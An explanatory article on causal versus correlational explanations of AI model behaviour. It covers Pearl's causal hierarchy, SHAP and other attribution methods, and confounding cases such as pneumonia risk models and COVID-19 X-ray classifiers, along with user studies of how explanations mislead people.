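# Causal and correlational explanations of AI model behaviour, and how correlations mislead deployers

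## What makes an explanation of a model's behaviour causal?

An explanation of an AI model's behaviour is an account of why the model gave a particular output or tends to give a certain kind of output, such as why a chatbot refused a question or a credit model turned down an applicant. Developers want explanations so that they can fix their models. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI model in its own product, service or decisions, usually without having built it. Deployers generally want explanations they can act on, for example by rewording a prompt or telling a customer what to change.

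A correlational explanation describes what tends to occur together with the model's output. A causal explanation identifies something that would change the output if someone altered it and held everything else fixed. "The assistant refuses long requests" could be either, and people who hear it rarely ask which.

### Long requests and a trigger word

Suppose a software company reviews the records of 1,000 requests to its AI support assistant, half of them long and half short. The assistant refused 20% of the long ones and 4% of the short ones. A manager concludes that length causes the refusals and proposes a character limit.

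A colleague then notices a trigger word, say "kill", which in this field mostly means stopping a program. The word appears in 250 of the 500 long requests and 50 of the 500 short ones. The assistant refuses 40% of the requests that contain it and none of the others.

| Requests | Number | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with the word | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| Long, without the word | 250 | 0 | 0% |
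| Short, with the word | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Short, without the word | 450 | 0 | 0% |

Length makes no difference to how often the assistant refuses, whether or not the requests contain the word. To check this, the colleague shortens the long requests but keeps the word, and the assistant refuses just as many. When she restores the length and removes the word, the refusals stop.

The manager was right about the correlation. Two things correlate when learning about one changes the probability of the other, and long requests are more likely to be refused. But suppose that users tend to paste in the error log when their program crashes. The log makes the request longer and also adds the word "kill". The log is then a confounder, a factor that influences two things and so makes them correlate even though neither causes the other.

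### Observing a value and setting it

The colleague performed an intervention, which means she set a variable to a chosen value from outside instead of observing the value it happened to take. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X equals x.

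A barometer example shows why the distinction needs its own symbol, do(). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, atmospheric pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, while the needle has no effect on the weather. Seeing a low reading therefore raises the probability of a storm (P(storm | low reading) > P(storm)). Pushing the needle down by hand breaks the link between the pressure and the needle, so the probability of a storm stays the same (P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm)).

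The philosopher James Woodward set four conditions that an outside change to X, or intervention, must meet to test whether X causes Y. The intervention alone must fix the value of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens in a drug trial when simply being given a pill makes patients feel better. It must not result from something that affects Y by another route. It must also leave the other causes of Y unchanged.

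The support assistant shows how easily a deployer can break the last of these. Suppose the company asks users to leave out their error logs. Requests get shorter, refusals fall, and someone writes in a report that length was to blame after all. But leaving out the logs also removed the word that was causing the refusals. The company now has a false belief about why refusals fell, and will wrongly expect the assistant to answer a six-word message about killing a process.

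Sometimes nobody can run the experiment. Pearl gives a formula for estimating the effect of an intervention from records alone, provided that one has measured the right variables: take the refusal rate within each group, with the word and without, and weight it by how common the group is among all requests. The word occurs in 30% of the 1,000 requests, so

P(refusal | do(long)) = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.12,

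and the sum for short requests comes out the same. The gap of 16 percentage points is gone. The catch is in the proviso. In the simplest case, with one cause, one effect and one variable that influences both, Pearl notes that the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumption that nothing else is at work. The colleague's edits did not depend on having guessed every confounder in advance, and that is much of the appeal of experiments.

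A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case had one thing been different. Suppose the assistant refused a request that contained "kill". In this example, it would have answered that request without the word, since removing the word ended all the refusals. Now suppose the assistant answered a request that did not contain the word. Even if adding "kill" to many requests produced refusals 40% of the time, that rate would not show whether the assistant would have refused this particular request with the word added.

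### Pearl's three levels

Pearl arranges these kinds of questions in a hierarchy of three levels. Association questions concern how seeing X should change one's belief about Y, written P(y | x). For example, sales records are enough to establish that a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention questions concern the effect of an action, written P(y | do(x)), such as what happens if the shop doubles the price. Old sales records are not enough to answer this, because customers may react differently from how they did when the price last went up, under other market conditions. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known, such as whether a headache would have stopped without the aspirin. Pearl writes this as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y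 was y′.

Counterfactuals can also concern a group. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, a November 2026 restatement of the hierarchy, includes the distribution of Y under do(X = x) among cases where X actually took another value. For the assistant, this is the refusal rate that the 300 requests containing the word would have had without it, which is zero, compared with the actual rate of 40%.

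The levels matter because an investigator can answer a question at one level only with information from that level or a higher one. Observational data alone, however plentiful, cannot answer questions about interventions, and experimental data alone cannot answer questions about counterfactuals. Pearl's reason for the second limit is that nobody can re-run a trial on the patients who took a drug to see how those same patients would have fared without it.

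It is easier to test what would have happened without a particular cause in an AI model than in a patient. A researcher can remove one word from a prompt and rerun the model with the same random numbers used to choose its output. The new run is about as close as possible to the same case without the word. If a deployer cannot control the randomness, two runs may differ by chance. Repeated runs with each prompt give the rate of a behaviour, which shows the intervention's effect across runs but not what would have happened in a particular run.

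### The same levels inside a model

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the hierarchy to research on the internals of language models, using refusal as its running example. A language model processes a prompt in successive layers, each of which computes numbers called activations.

An association between a model's activations and its behaviour is not enough to make an explanation causal. For example, an investigator might collect prompts, label each by whether the model refused or complied, and record the activations at one layer. If the activations predict refusal, the investigator can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, meaning that an outside classifier could detect it from the activations. This does not show that the model represents refusal there, let alone that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects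 both the activations and the refusal.

To intervene, the investigator overwrites the activations with chosen values, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the refusal rate with the usual one. A difference supports the claim that changing these activations affects refusal under the test conditions. It does not show that they are the only refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network may also produce refusals, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

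The counterfactual question is what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. The answer covers only that one pass through the network. Joshi and colleagues argue that extending it to other prompts requires a structural model, which is a set of equations for how the variables inside the network depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate a full counterfactual with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The question is what the model would have written if layer 5 had taken the values it takes for "The Colosseum is in". To answer it, the investigator must first infer the background factors that explain the observed run, then replace the layer 5 values, then run the computation forward with the background factors unchanged. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers who swap activations usually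 perform only the replacement, so most counterfactual claims in the field are interventional claims stated in stronger language. In a pilot survey of 186 claims, they found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports.

That standard may be too strict for claims about specific numbers inside a model. Karimi (2026) points out in *Position*, a paper on explainable AI, that the background factors in a deterministic network are the input and any outside randomness, both of which an investigator can hold fixed. So if a claim is about what the model would have output had certain internal values been different, changing those values and observing the output seems to answer it. The concern raised by Joshi and colleagues applies when the claim is about a concept, such as what the model would have written had it not represented the tower as being in France. Nobody knows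 exactly which numbers make up that concept, and overwriting some of them may also disturb how later layers process the rest.

Pearl's levels sort questions by the evidence they need. Woodward's account of causal explanation, interventionism, adds that an explanation must let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. On this account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. The standard illustration is a man who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. The pills don't explain this, because he would not have got pregnant without them either. Length likewise doesn't explain the support assistant's refusals. An explanation need not be a law of nature to pass this test. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part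 II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) describes an imaginary plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser by a simple linear formula. The formula is explanatory because we can use it to work out how much taller the plant would have grown with more water, but the explanation is shallow because the formula fails if someone pours on a whole season's water on the last day. Deeper explanations hold under a wider range of changes. "Removing the word ends the refusals" is shallow in this sense, and a company that also knew what happens with synonyms, or with requests in French, would have a deeper explanation.

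### Why reading the computation is not enough

This much effort may seem odd for a computer program. Nobody can see the whole mechanism of a patient or an economy, but anyone with a neural network's files can list every number in it and every operation it performs. The Stanford AI Lab, in a blog post on causal methods, calls this something of a paradox. The causal relations between all the components are visible, and one can trace the arithmetic from the prompt to the answer.

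The walk-through does not answer deployers' questions, such as whether the model treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. First, it records only one run, so it does not show what would have happened with another prompt. Second, deployers ask about words, topics and customers, but the arithmetic contains only numbers, and Karimi observes that tracking billions of low-level nodes does not scale to human comprehension.

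The Stanford AI Lab describes a tiny network that correctly adds three numbers, and asks how it does so. The network may add the first two numbers, then add the third to the subtotal. To test this, researchers can run it on 1, 3 and 5, where the subtotal would be 4 and the answer is 9, and on 4, 5 and 6, where the subtotal would be 9. They can then find the part of the network that seems to hold the subtotal and copy its value from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the first run's output changes to 9 + 5 = 14. If the output matches the prediction for all inputs, that part of the network does play the role of the subtotal.

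The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to Woodward's account by Franklin-Hall and Weslake. They argue that the account must always favour the most detailed explanation, because that explanation will always answer more what-if questions than a coarser one. For a neural network, the best explanation would then be the complete list of operations. Perhaps it is by that count, but the extra questions it answers are ones deployers don't ask, such as "what if this one weight had been slightly larger?"

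A deployer looking for causes therefore has to decide whether to vary the input, the model's internals or its training data. For the support assistant's refusal, the cause in the input is the word "kill". The cause in the internals would be whatever activations the word produces and the refusal depends on. The cause in the training data might be a batch of examples that paired the word with refusals. All three can be true of the same refusal, but they are tested differently. Testing an edited prompt takes one more run, and importance scores, which assign part of an output to each feature of the input, are meant to identify the cause without hand-made edits. Changing internals requires access to them, which a company that rents its model over the internet usually lacks. Testing the training data directly requires retraining the model without the suspect examples.

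### Causes of the output and causes of the outcome

Many models predict events in the world, such as a storm, an illness or a missed loan payment. An explanation of the prediction can be fully causal without identifying any cause of the event.

If a weather model takes a barometer reading as an input, and changing that reading always changes the forecast when everything else is held fixed, then the reading's effect is a fully satisfactory causal explanation of the forecast. However, it does not help anyone prevent the storm.

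An input can affect a model's decision without affecting the outcome the model predicts, and the two are easier to confuse when the input looks like something a person could sensibly change. Suppose a lender's model gives higher scores to applicants who have lived at the same address for a long time. Changing an applicant's entry from one year to ten turns a rejection into an approval, so the field influences the decision. This doesn't show that staying at one address makes anyone more likely to repay. A steady income might explain both the long tenancy and the repayments. If so, an applicant who delays moving to improve their score would get the loan but be just as likely to default as before.

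Karimi distinguishes the predictive model from the causal model of the world, and sorts questions accordingly. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world that produced the data, while "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a decision of the model. He also offers a proof that explainable AI needs the true causal model of the process behind the data, but it shows only that anyone with a wrong causal model will get at least one of six types of question wrong. One of its assumptions is already that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six. The proof doesn't show that every question needs the true model of the world. For example, the company with the support assistant could find out why the assistant refused requests without any theory of why programs crash.

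Some questions require knowledge of both the world and the model. Suppose a rejected applicant asks whether a better-paid job would change the lender's decision. Editing the income field and re-running the model gives an incomplete answer, because a new job also resets "years with current employer" to zero. The lender has to know how the new job would change the applicant's circumstances, and then how the model would respond to the updated form.

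## How do correlational explanations mislead the people who act on them?

The lender in the last example had to know how a new job would change the applicant's circumstances before it could give useful advice. Hospitals have the same problem with more at stake. A medical model learns from past patients' records, which reflect what doctors did as well as how ill the patients were.

### Asthma and pneumonia

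*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project, involving several institutions, that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

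Researchers on the project also tried a method that produces rules people can read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true of the records because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

In the notation of the previous section, the records give P(death | asthma), the death rate of asthmatics under the doctors' usual practice. Someone deciding whether to admit a patient needs P(death | asthma, do(send home)), the death rate if asthmatics were sent home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home, while the death rate among all pneumonia patients is 11%. A model trained on the records predicts that asthmatics are among the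 patients least likely to die. If a hospital follows the model and sends them home, their death rate rises from 5% to 20%. Asthmatics had a low death rate only because doctors considered asthma dangerous and gave them intensive care, so the pattern disappears once the hospital stops providing that care.

The networks harmed no patients because the project used logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could see the weight on that feature and change it from negative to positive. The team could also have repaired the networks, such as by retraining them without the asthmatic patients, but it worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network could have learned to recommend sending them home.

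Later work suggests they were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same research. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and it also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. This is probably because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, although Caruana and colleagues only suspect this and say it needs checking.

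The same model can be right for one user and dangerous for another. In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care hospitals already give, and its forecast doesn't change that care, whereas a doctor's decision does.

The asthma entry affects the model's output, just as the barometer reading does in the weather model. "Asthma lowers the risk score" misleads only if someone takes it to describe what asthma does to patients. The doctors avoided this mistake because they already knew a lot about asthma. It's less clear that anyone would have caught an equally false lesson about, say, sodium levels.

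### X-rays and the hospitals they came from

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported that their models could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that such models relied on confounding factors. They started with one model representative of those in dozens of studies and made small changes to it. They audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The models performed well on held-out images from the sources that supplied their training data, but worse on images from new sources.

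Much of this came from how researchers had assembled the training data. COVID-19 was new and images of it were scarce, so researchers typically took positive cases from one collection and negative cases from another. X-rays from different hospitals differ in ways unrelated to the lungs, such as the lettering and arrows staff add or how the patient stands. The source of an image was therefore a confounder, because it determined both the image's diagnostic label and the marks on it.

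In an extreme case, hospital A supplies every positive image and hospital B every negative one. A model that detects only hospital A's lettering will then classify every image correctly. It will also pass the usual test on images set aside before training, because those images carry the same lettering. If hospital A then installs the model, all of its patients will test positive. This is a failure under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to test a model and the inputs it receives in use.

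The X-ray model fails because the pattern it relies on doesn't exist in the new hospital, whereas sending asthmatics home would destroy the pattern the asthma rule relies on. The two failures also call for different checks. Testing on images from hospitals that contributed no training data can expose a model that depends on lettering. Testing the asthma model on other hospitals' patients could easily miss its problem, because doctors there also send asthmatics to intensive care, so the rule would look just as accurate.

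It is uncertain how widely hospitals used such models on patients. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where DeGrave and his co-authors worked, reported evidence that multiple hospitals had deployed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but could not establish whether the hospitals used it for treatment or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, partly because most doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

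### Scores that reflect what clinicians already suspect

Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. Skipping the test does not itself lower a patient's risk. The model had picked up the doctors' judgement from the records, and a score based on such judgements will look accurate but give doctors little new information.

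Such a score can be accurate and still come too late. Suppose a hospital installs a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and one of its inputs is whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect an infection, so the score jumps once a doctor has acted. Patients with high scores do have sepsis more often than others.

An evaluation that counts every prediction up to the diagnosis gives the model credit for the doctor's suspicion. To measure what the model adds, an evaluator would have to leave out predictions made after the doctor's order. The remaining predictions may well be harder, since doctors act quickly on obvious cases, but they are the ones made early enough for a warning to help.

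A hospital manager who learns that high scores correlate with sepsis can't conclude from this that clinicians will detect sepsis sooner by using the score. To find that out, the manager has to ask when each prediction was made and what the staff already knew at the time, because an overall accuracy figure includes neither.

### Advice from a counterfactual explanation

Doctors could reject the asthma rule because they had medical training. Several experiments have examined how people without such knowledge give advice or make decisions after reading an explanation.

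Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree. Others seem irrelevant, such as owning an office plant, or are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse.

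Tešić and Hahn divided the participants at random into three groups. The control group of 30 heard nothing about AI. The second group of 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 learned this and also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, which states what change to the input would have changed the prediction. One explanation was that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

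All participants then answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. One was whether they would expect people with, say, an office plant to earn more. The other was whether they would recommend that Tom get one to try to raise his salary. The first question concerns a correlation and the second an intervention, so the experiment could show which belief the explanations changed.

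People who read the explanations were more willing to recommend the actions than people in either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons), whereas the prediction alone made no detectable difference (p = 0.74). On the question about correlation, both groups that heard about the AI system gave higher ratings than the control group, and adding explanations did not raise the ratings significantly further. The explanations therefore made people more inclined to act on the factors without making them think the factors were much better predictors of salary.

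The effect was clearest for the less plausible influences on pay. The groups did not differ significantly on education or on working in the private or public sector, which most people already believe affect pay, but they did on the other seven factors taken together. Tešić and Hahn point out that ratings for education and sector were already high, which left little room for an increase.

The overall effect was small, and Tešić and Hahn acknowledge that 93 people were too few to measure it well. The experimenters also wrote the explanations themselves, without a real model or dataset. Some participants may have taken a sentence about office plants as a hint that the experimenters wanted them to recommend one. People spending their own money might be more careful.

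Tešić and Hahn ran a second experiment with 271 people, partly to test a remedy. Half the participants in each group saw a note. For those who received explanations, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors might not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations were also about correlations. Among people who had read explanations, the note lowered willingness to recommend the actions (p = 0.01), to a level not significantly different from that of people who had seen only the prediction.

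That is a real improvement, but only a partial one. In this larger experiment, the prediction alone also raised willingness to act above the control group's level (p = 0.02), and the note had no significant effect on people who had seen only the prediction. Participants also read the note immediately before the questions and got a reminder of it, so a sentence in a user manual would probably have less effect.

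People make a similar leap with importance scores. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people without technical training about mock-ups of different kinds of explanation. One was a bar chart of what mattered most to a prediction of diabetes risk. A participant saw that body weight had a longer bar than exercise and said, "I think I will focus on changing what I ate", instead of going to the gym every day. Another preferred to focus on blood sugar and ignore calories, because calories had the lower score. But what a person eats affects their blood sugar, so a low score for calories doesn't show that eating less would achieve little.

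The numbers on the charts were placeholders that no model had produced, yet some participants readily read the bar charts as health plans. Jin and colleagues don't report how many did, so the interviews don't establish how common this reading is.

### Counsellors at a public employment service

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment run from October 2019 to June 2020 at a public employment service in an EU country. When someone registered as unemployed, a counsellor had to rate the person's risk of still being out of work a year later as low, medium or high. An algorithm suggested a rating, which the counsellor could keep or replace.

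Counsellors at six job centres saw the algorithm's suggested rating and score. At three of the centres, 79 counsellors also saw an explanation of the rating, produced with SHAP, a widely used method for computing importance scores. For a high-risk rating, the explanation listed the six features that raised the predicted risk most. The 77 counsellors at the other three centres saw no explanation. In December 2021 Wan and colleagues collected data on who had stayed unemployed, so they could check the counsellors' final ratings against the outcome.

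The researchers wanted to study cases where an explanation contradicted what counsellors believed. To find a feature that would produce such cases, they looked at the centres without explanations and checked which features correlated with high ratings from the algorithm and which correlated with counsellors changing those ratings. College education stood out because the algorithm tended to rate graduates as higher-risk and counsellors tended to lower those ratings.

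In the 5,728 cases that the algorithm rated high-risk, counsellors' final ratings were less accurate when the explanation they saw listed college education among its six reasons. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower, on top of a 3.5-point drop associated with seeing any other kind of explanation. Wan and colleagues compared these cases with cases at the other centres in which the counsellor saw no explanation, but one would have listed college education.

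The loss was largest in cases where counsellors overrode the algorithm. But the explanation may have affected which ratings they overrode, so the overridden cases at the two sets of centres may have differed from the start.

People in the salary experiment relied too heavily on a correlation when deciding what to do. The counsellors may have made the reverse mistake and rejected a useful correlation because it sounded like a false causal claim. The statement "College education raises the predicted risk" can support a sound forecast even if a degree helps everyone who has one, for example if the graduates who registered had mostly trained for a shrinking industry. A counsellor who takes the statement to mean that degrees keep people out of work will find it absurd and may reject a correct rating as a result.

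This interpretation goes further than the data. Wan and colleagues say the counsellors attributed too much causal force to the conflicting feature, but they inferred this from the whole group's ratings and did not ask the counsellors how they understood the explanations. A counsellor who understood that the list reported correlations might still have trusted the algorithm less after seeing a reason that looked wrong.

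*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, examined how explanations that agreed with the counsellors affected their confidence in their final ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. It compared cases in which the counsellors themselves relied on at least four of the six listed features with cases in which they relied on none. Showing the explanation raised confidence by 0.28 points more in the close-match cases, but the difference shrank to 0.03 points when the comparison group included cases with one or two matching features. The explanation gave counsellors little reason to be more confident, since a list of familiar features does not make a prediction more likely to be correct.

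The experiment's main weakness is that Wan and colleagues randomised the explanations by job centre, because technical limitations prevented them from randomising by counsellor. There were only six centres, so the results are less precise than the thousands of cases make them look. Six centres can be divided into two groups of three in just 20 ways, and even if the explanations had no effect, the most extreme of those divisions would come up one time in 20.

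Wan and colleagues reply that counsellors at different centres were comparable, and that the effect on confidence grew as the explanations matched the counsellors' beliefs more closely. A general difference between centres, such as more confident staff at one of them, would not produce that pattern. The reply is weaker for the finding about college education. The accuracy of ratings for graduates could differ between the two groups even without the explanations if graduates had worse prospects in some towns, or if some centres had more experience with them. The pandemic also began halfway through the experiment and may have affected local job markets unequally. The 10-point loss is a good reason to test explanations on the people who will use them, but it is a poor estimate of the loss at another organisation.

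### Questions an explanation cannot answer

Correlational explanations mislead people partly because readers don't notice when they are supplying an answer that the explanation doesn't contain. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw explanations of models that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease. The researchers used only simple models whose workings they could inspect, so that the explanations would be accurate and any misunderstanding would have to come from how participants read them.

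For each explanation, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, one kind of explanation was a chart of how important each factor was to the model overall. The statement that participants could not judge from it was that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk, because the chart didn't show whether a factor raised or lowered the risk.

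Participants did much better on statements that the explanation settled than on those it left open. With the importance chart, 68% judged the settled statement correctly, compared with 85% for a plot of how the prediction changed as two factors varied. Counterfactual explanations gave the best result on the open statements, at 39%, while guessing among three answers would give 33%. People who misread the importance chart were more confident in their answers than people who recognised its limits.

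The evidence is mixed for Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that easily understood explanations are especially easy to over-interpret. The importance chart and the plot were easier to understand than the counterfactual explanations and led to more over-interpretation. But the fourth type, which displayed the model's own equation or decision tree, was hard to understand and not significantly better than the chart or the plot at preventing false inferences. Each type also had only one open statement per participant, so some of the differences may come from the choice of statements. The study does support the weaker claim that a reader who correctly reports what an explanation shows may still be wrong about what follows from it.

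*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026) examines how such errors arise and how to correct them. The researchers first interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Four of them used one applicant's importance scores to infer how to improve the result. One reasoned that three features had counted against the applicant, so their values must be low and should go up. But the scores show only that the applicant's current values lowered the prediction, not whether raising those values would increase it.

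Participants drew similar inferences from the other explanations. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in a counterfactual explanation were the ones that had mattered most to the original score. All nine judged a feature's importance by the slope of a curve that showed how the score would change as that feature varied. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people can't read them correctly without knowing technical details that the explanations hide.

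Giving people more explanations did not reliably help. Participants who could see all three kinds side by side had the answers to all the questions in front of them, but they often stayed with the kind they found most intuitive. When another explanation seemed to agree, some took this as confirmation of an inference that neither explanation supported.

Xuan and colleagues then tested a chatbot with 316 people online. Some participants saw only an explanation and a short note about its meaning. Others could also question the chatbot, which told them when a question went beyond the explanation and why. For another group, the chatbot also supplied a second explanation that could answer the question. Everyone later took a test without the chatbot. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that participants correctly said they could not answer from the explanation.

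| What participants received | Importance scores | Curves for single features |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also gives a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

On questions that the importance scores could answer, accuracy rose from 67.6% without the chatbot to about 80% with either version, so the chatbot did not simply teach people to answer "cannot tell" to every question. Some of the gain may come from practice, since the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants and spent about six minutes longer on the study. Practice is a harder explanation to support for the difference between the two chatbots, because people spent similar amounts of time with both.

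Even with the better chatbot, participants gave a definite answer to more than a third of the questions that the explanation could not answer. Many had wanted such answers from the start, since about three quarters of the questions people asked the chatbots went beyond the explanation they were shown. People shown importance scores often asked what the applicant should change.

People who were helped to understand the limits of the importance scores also rated the explanation as less detailed than people who had no such help, although both groups saw the same explanation. The rating recovered when the chatbot offered a second explanation. A company that chooses between explanations by user satisfaction could therefore choose the version that doesn't state its limits.

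## Do feature importance scores show what caused an output?

Some feature importance scores measure the effect of changing the input, averaged over many possible changes. Others measure correlation, and both kinds are called SHAP.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's contribution is the profit with them minus the profit without them, and it varies with who else is there. The Shapley value averages that contribution over every group the employee could join:

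φ_i = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (|D| − |S| − 1)! / |D|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here D is the set of all employees, |D| is the number of employees, S is a group that does not include employee i, and v(S) is the profit that group makes. The fraction is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Suppose Ann alone would make £60, Ben alone £20, and the two together £100. Ann adds £60 if she arrives first and £80 if she arrives second, so her Shapley value is the average, £70. Ben's is £30, and the two values add up to the full £100 profit.

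Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It treats a model's features as employees and the model's output as the profit to be shared among them. The scores add up to the difference between the output for this case and the model's average output. If a lender's model puts one applicant's risk of default at 30% and the average is 20%, the applicant's scores add up to 10 percentage points. Calculating the scores exactly can require considering every possible group of features. Twenty features form more than a million groups, so the software usually works from a sample of them or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

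LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of one input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the features, to those outputs and uses the weights as the importance scores. The scores describe how the output responds to small changes in that input, if the simple model fits those outputs well.

For images, a saliency map highlights the pixels that matter most. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one pixel changes very slightly. Gradients can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but at x = 1 the gradient is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along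 a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual one.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

SHAP bases a feature's score on how the model's output changes when that feature is left out, but most models can't run with part of the input missing. SHAP therefore fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the resulting outputs. Whether the score is causal depends on which cases those values come from.

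Conditioning takes the missing values only from cases that match the known features, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output among cases where the features in S have these values. Intervening takes them from all cases, so v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], the average output when someone sets the features in S and lets the rest vary as they usually do. The two agree if the features are independent, which they rarely are.

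Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, x2 is always a copy of x1, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. For the case (1, 1), the average outputs are:

| Known features | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
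| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If we observe that x2 is 1, we can infer that x1 is also 1, but setting x2 to 1 ourselves has no effect on x1, which is still 0 half the time.

With two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds once the other feature is known. Under conditioning, each feature adds 1/2 on its own and 0 once the other is known, so each scores 1/4. Under intervening, x1 adds 1/2 in both cases and scores 1/2, while x2 scores 0.

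The support assistant from the first section had a 40% chance of refusing a long request containing "kill", compared with an average of 12%. Conditioning attributes 24 of the 28 extra percentage points to the word and 4 to the length, which gets a share because long requests contain the word more often. Intervening attributes all 28 to the word. The manager who wanted a character limit could cite the conditional score as support.

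Janzing and colleagues argue for intervening, on the grounds that a program's inputs cause its output. Whether or not a higher income leads to a longer tenancy, anyone can enter any combination of the two into the program. The calculation needs no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs determine the output. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditioning, and filled in features independently only as an approximation that was easier to compute. If Janzing and colleagues are right, the approximation was better than the definition, and researchers who tried to improve it made the scores worse.

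Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice depends on the purpose. They recommend intervening when the explanation is for a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know about the bank's model. To test this, they trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by score, and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the scores had been calculated by intervening.

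The definition of the score made that result almost inevitable. For a model that adds up weighted features, a feature's interventional score is β_i(x_i − μ_i), its weight times the distance of its value from the average. The output changes by exactly this amount when someone sets the feature to its average. The test confirms what the score measures, but it isn't separate evidence that applicants would benefit from seeing the score.

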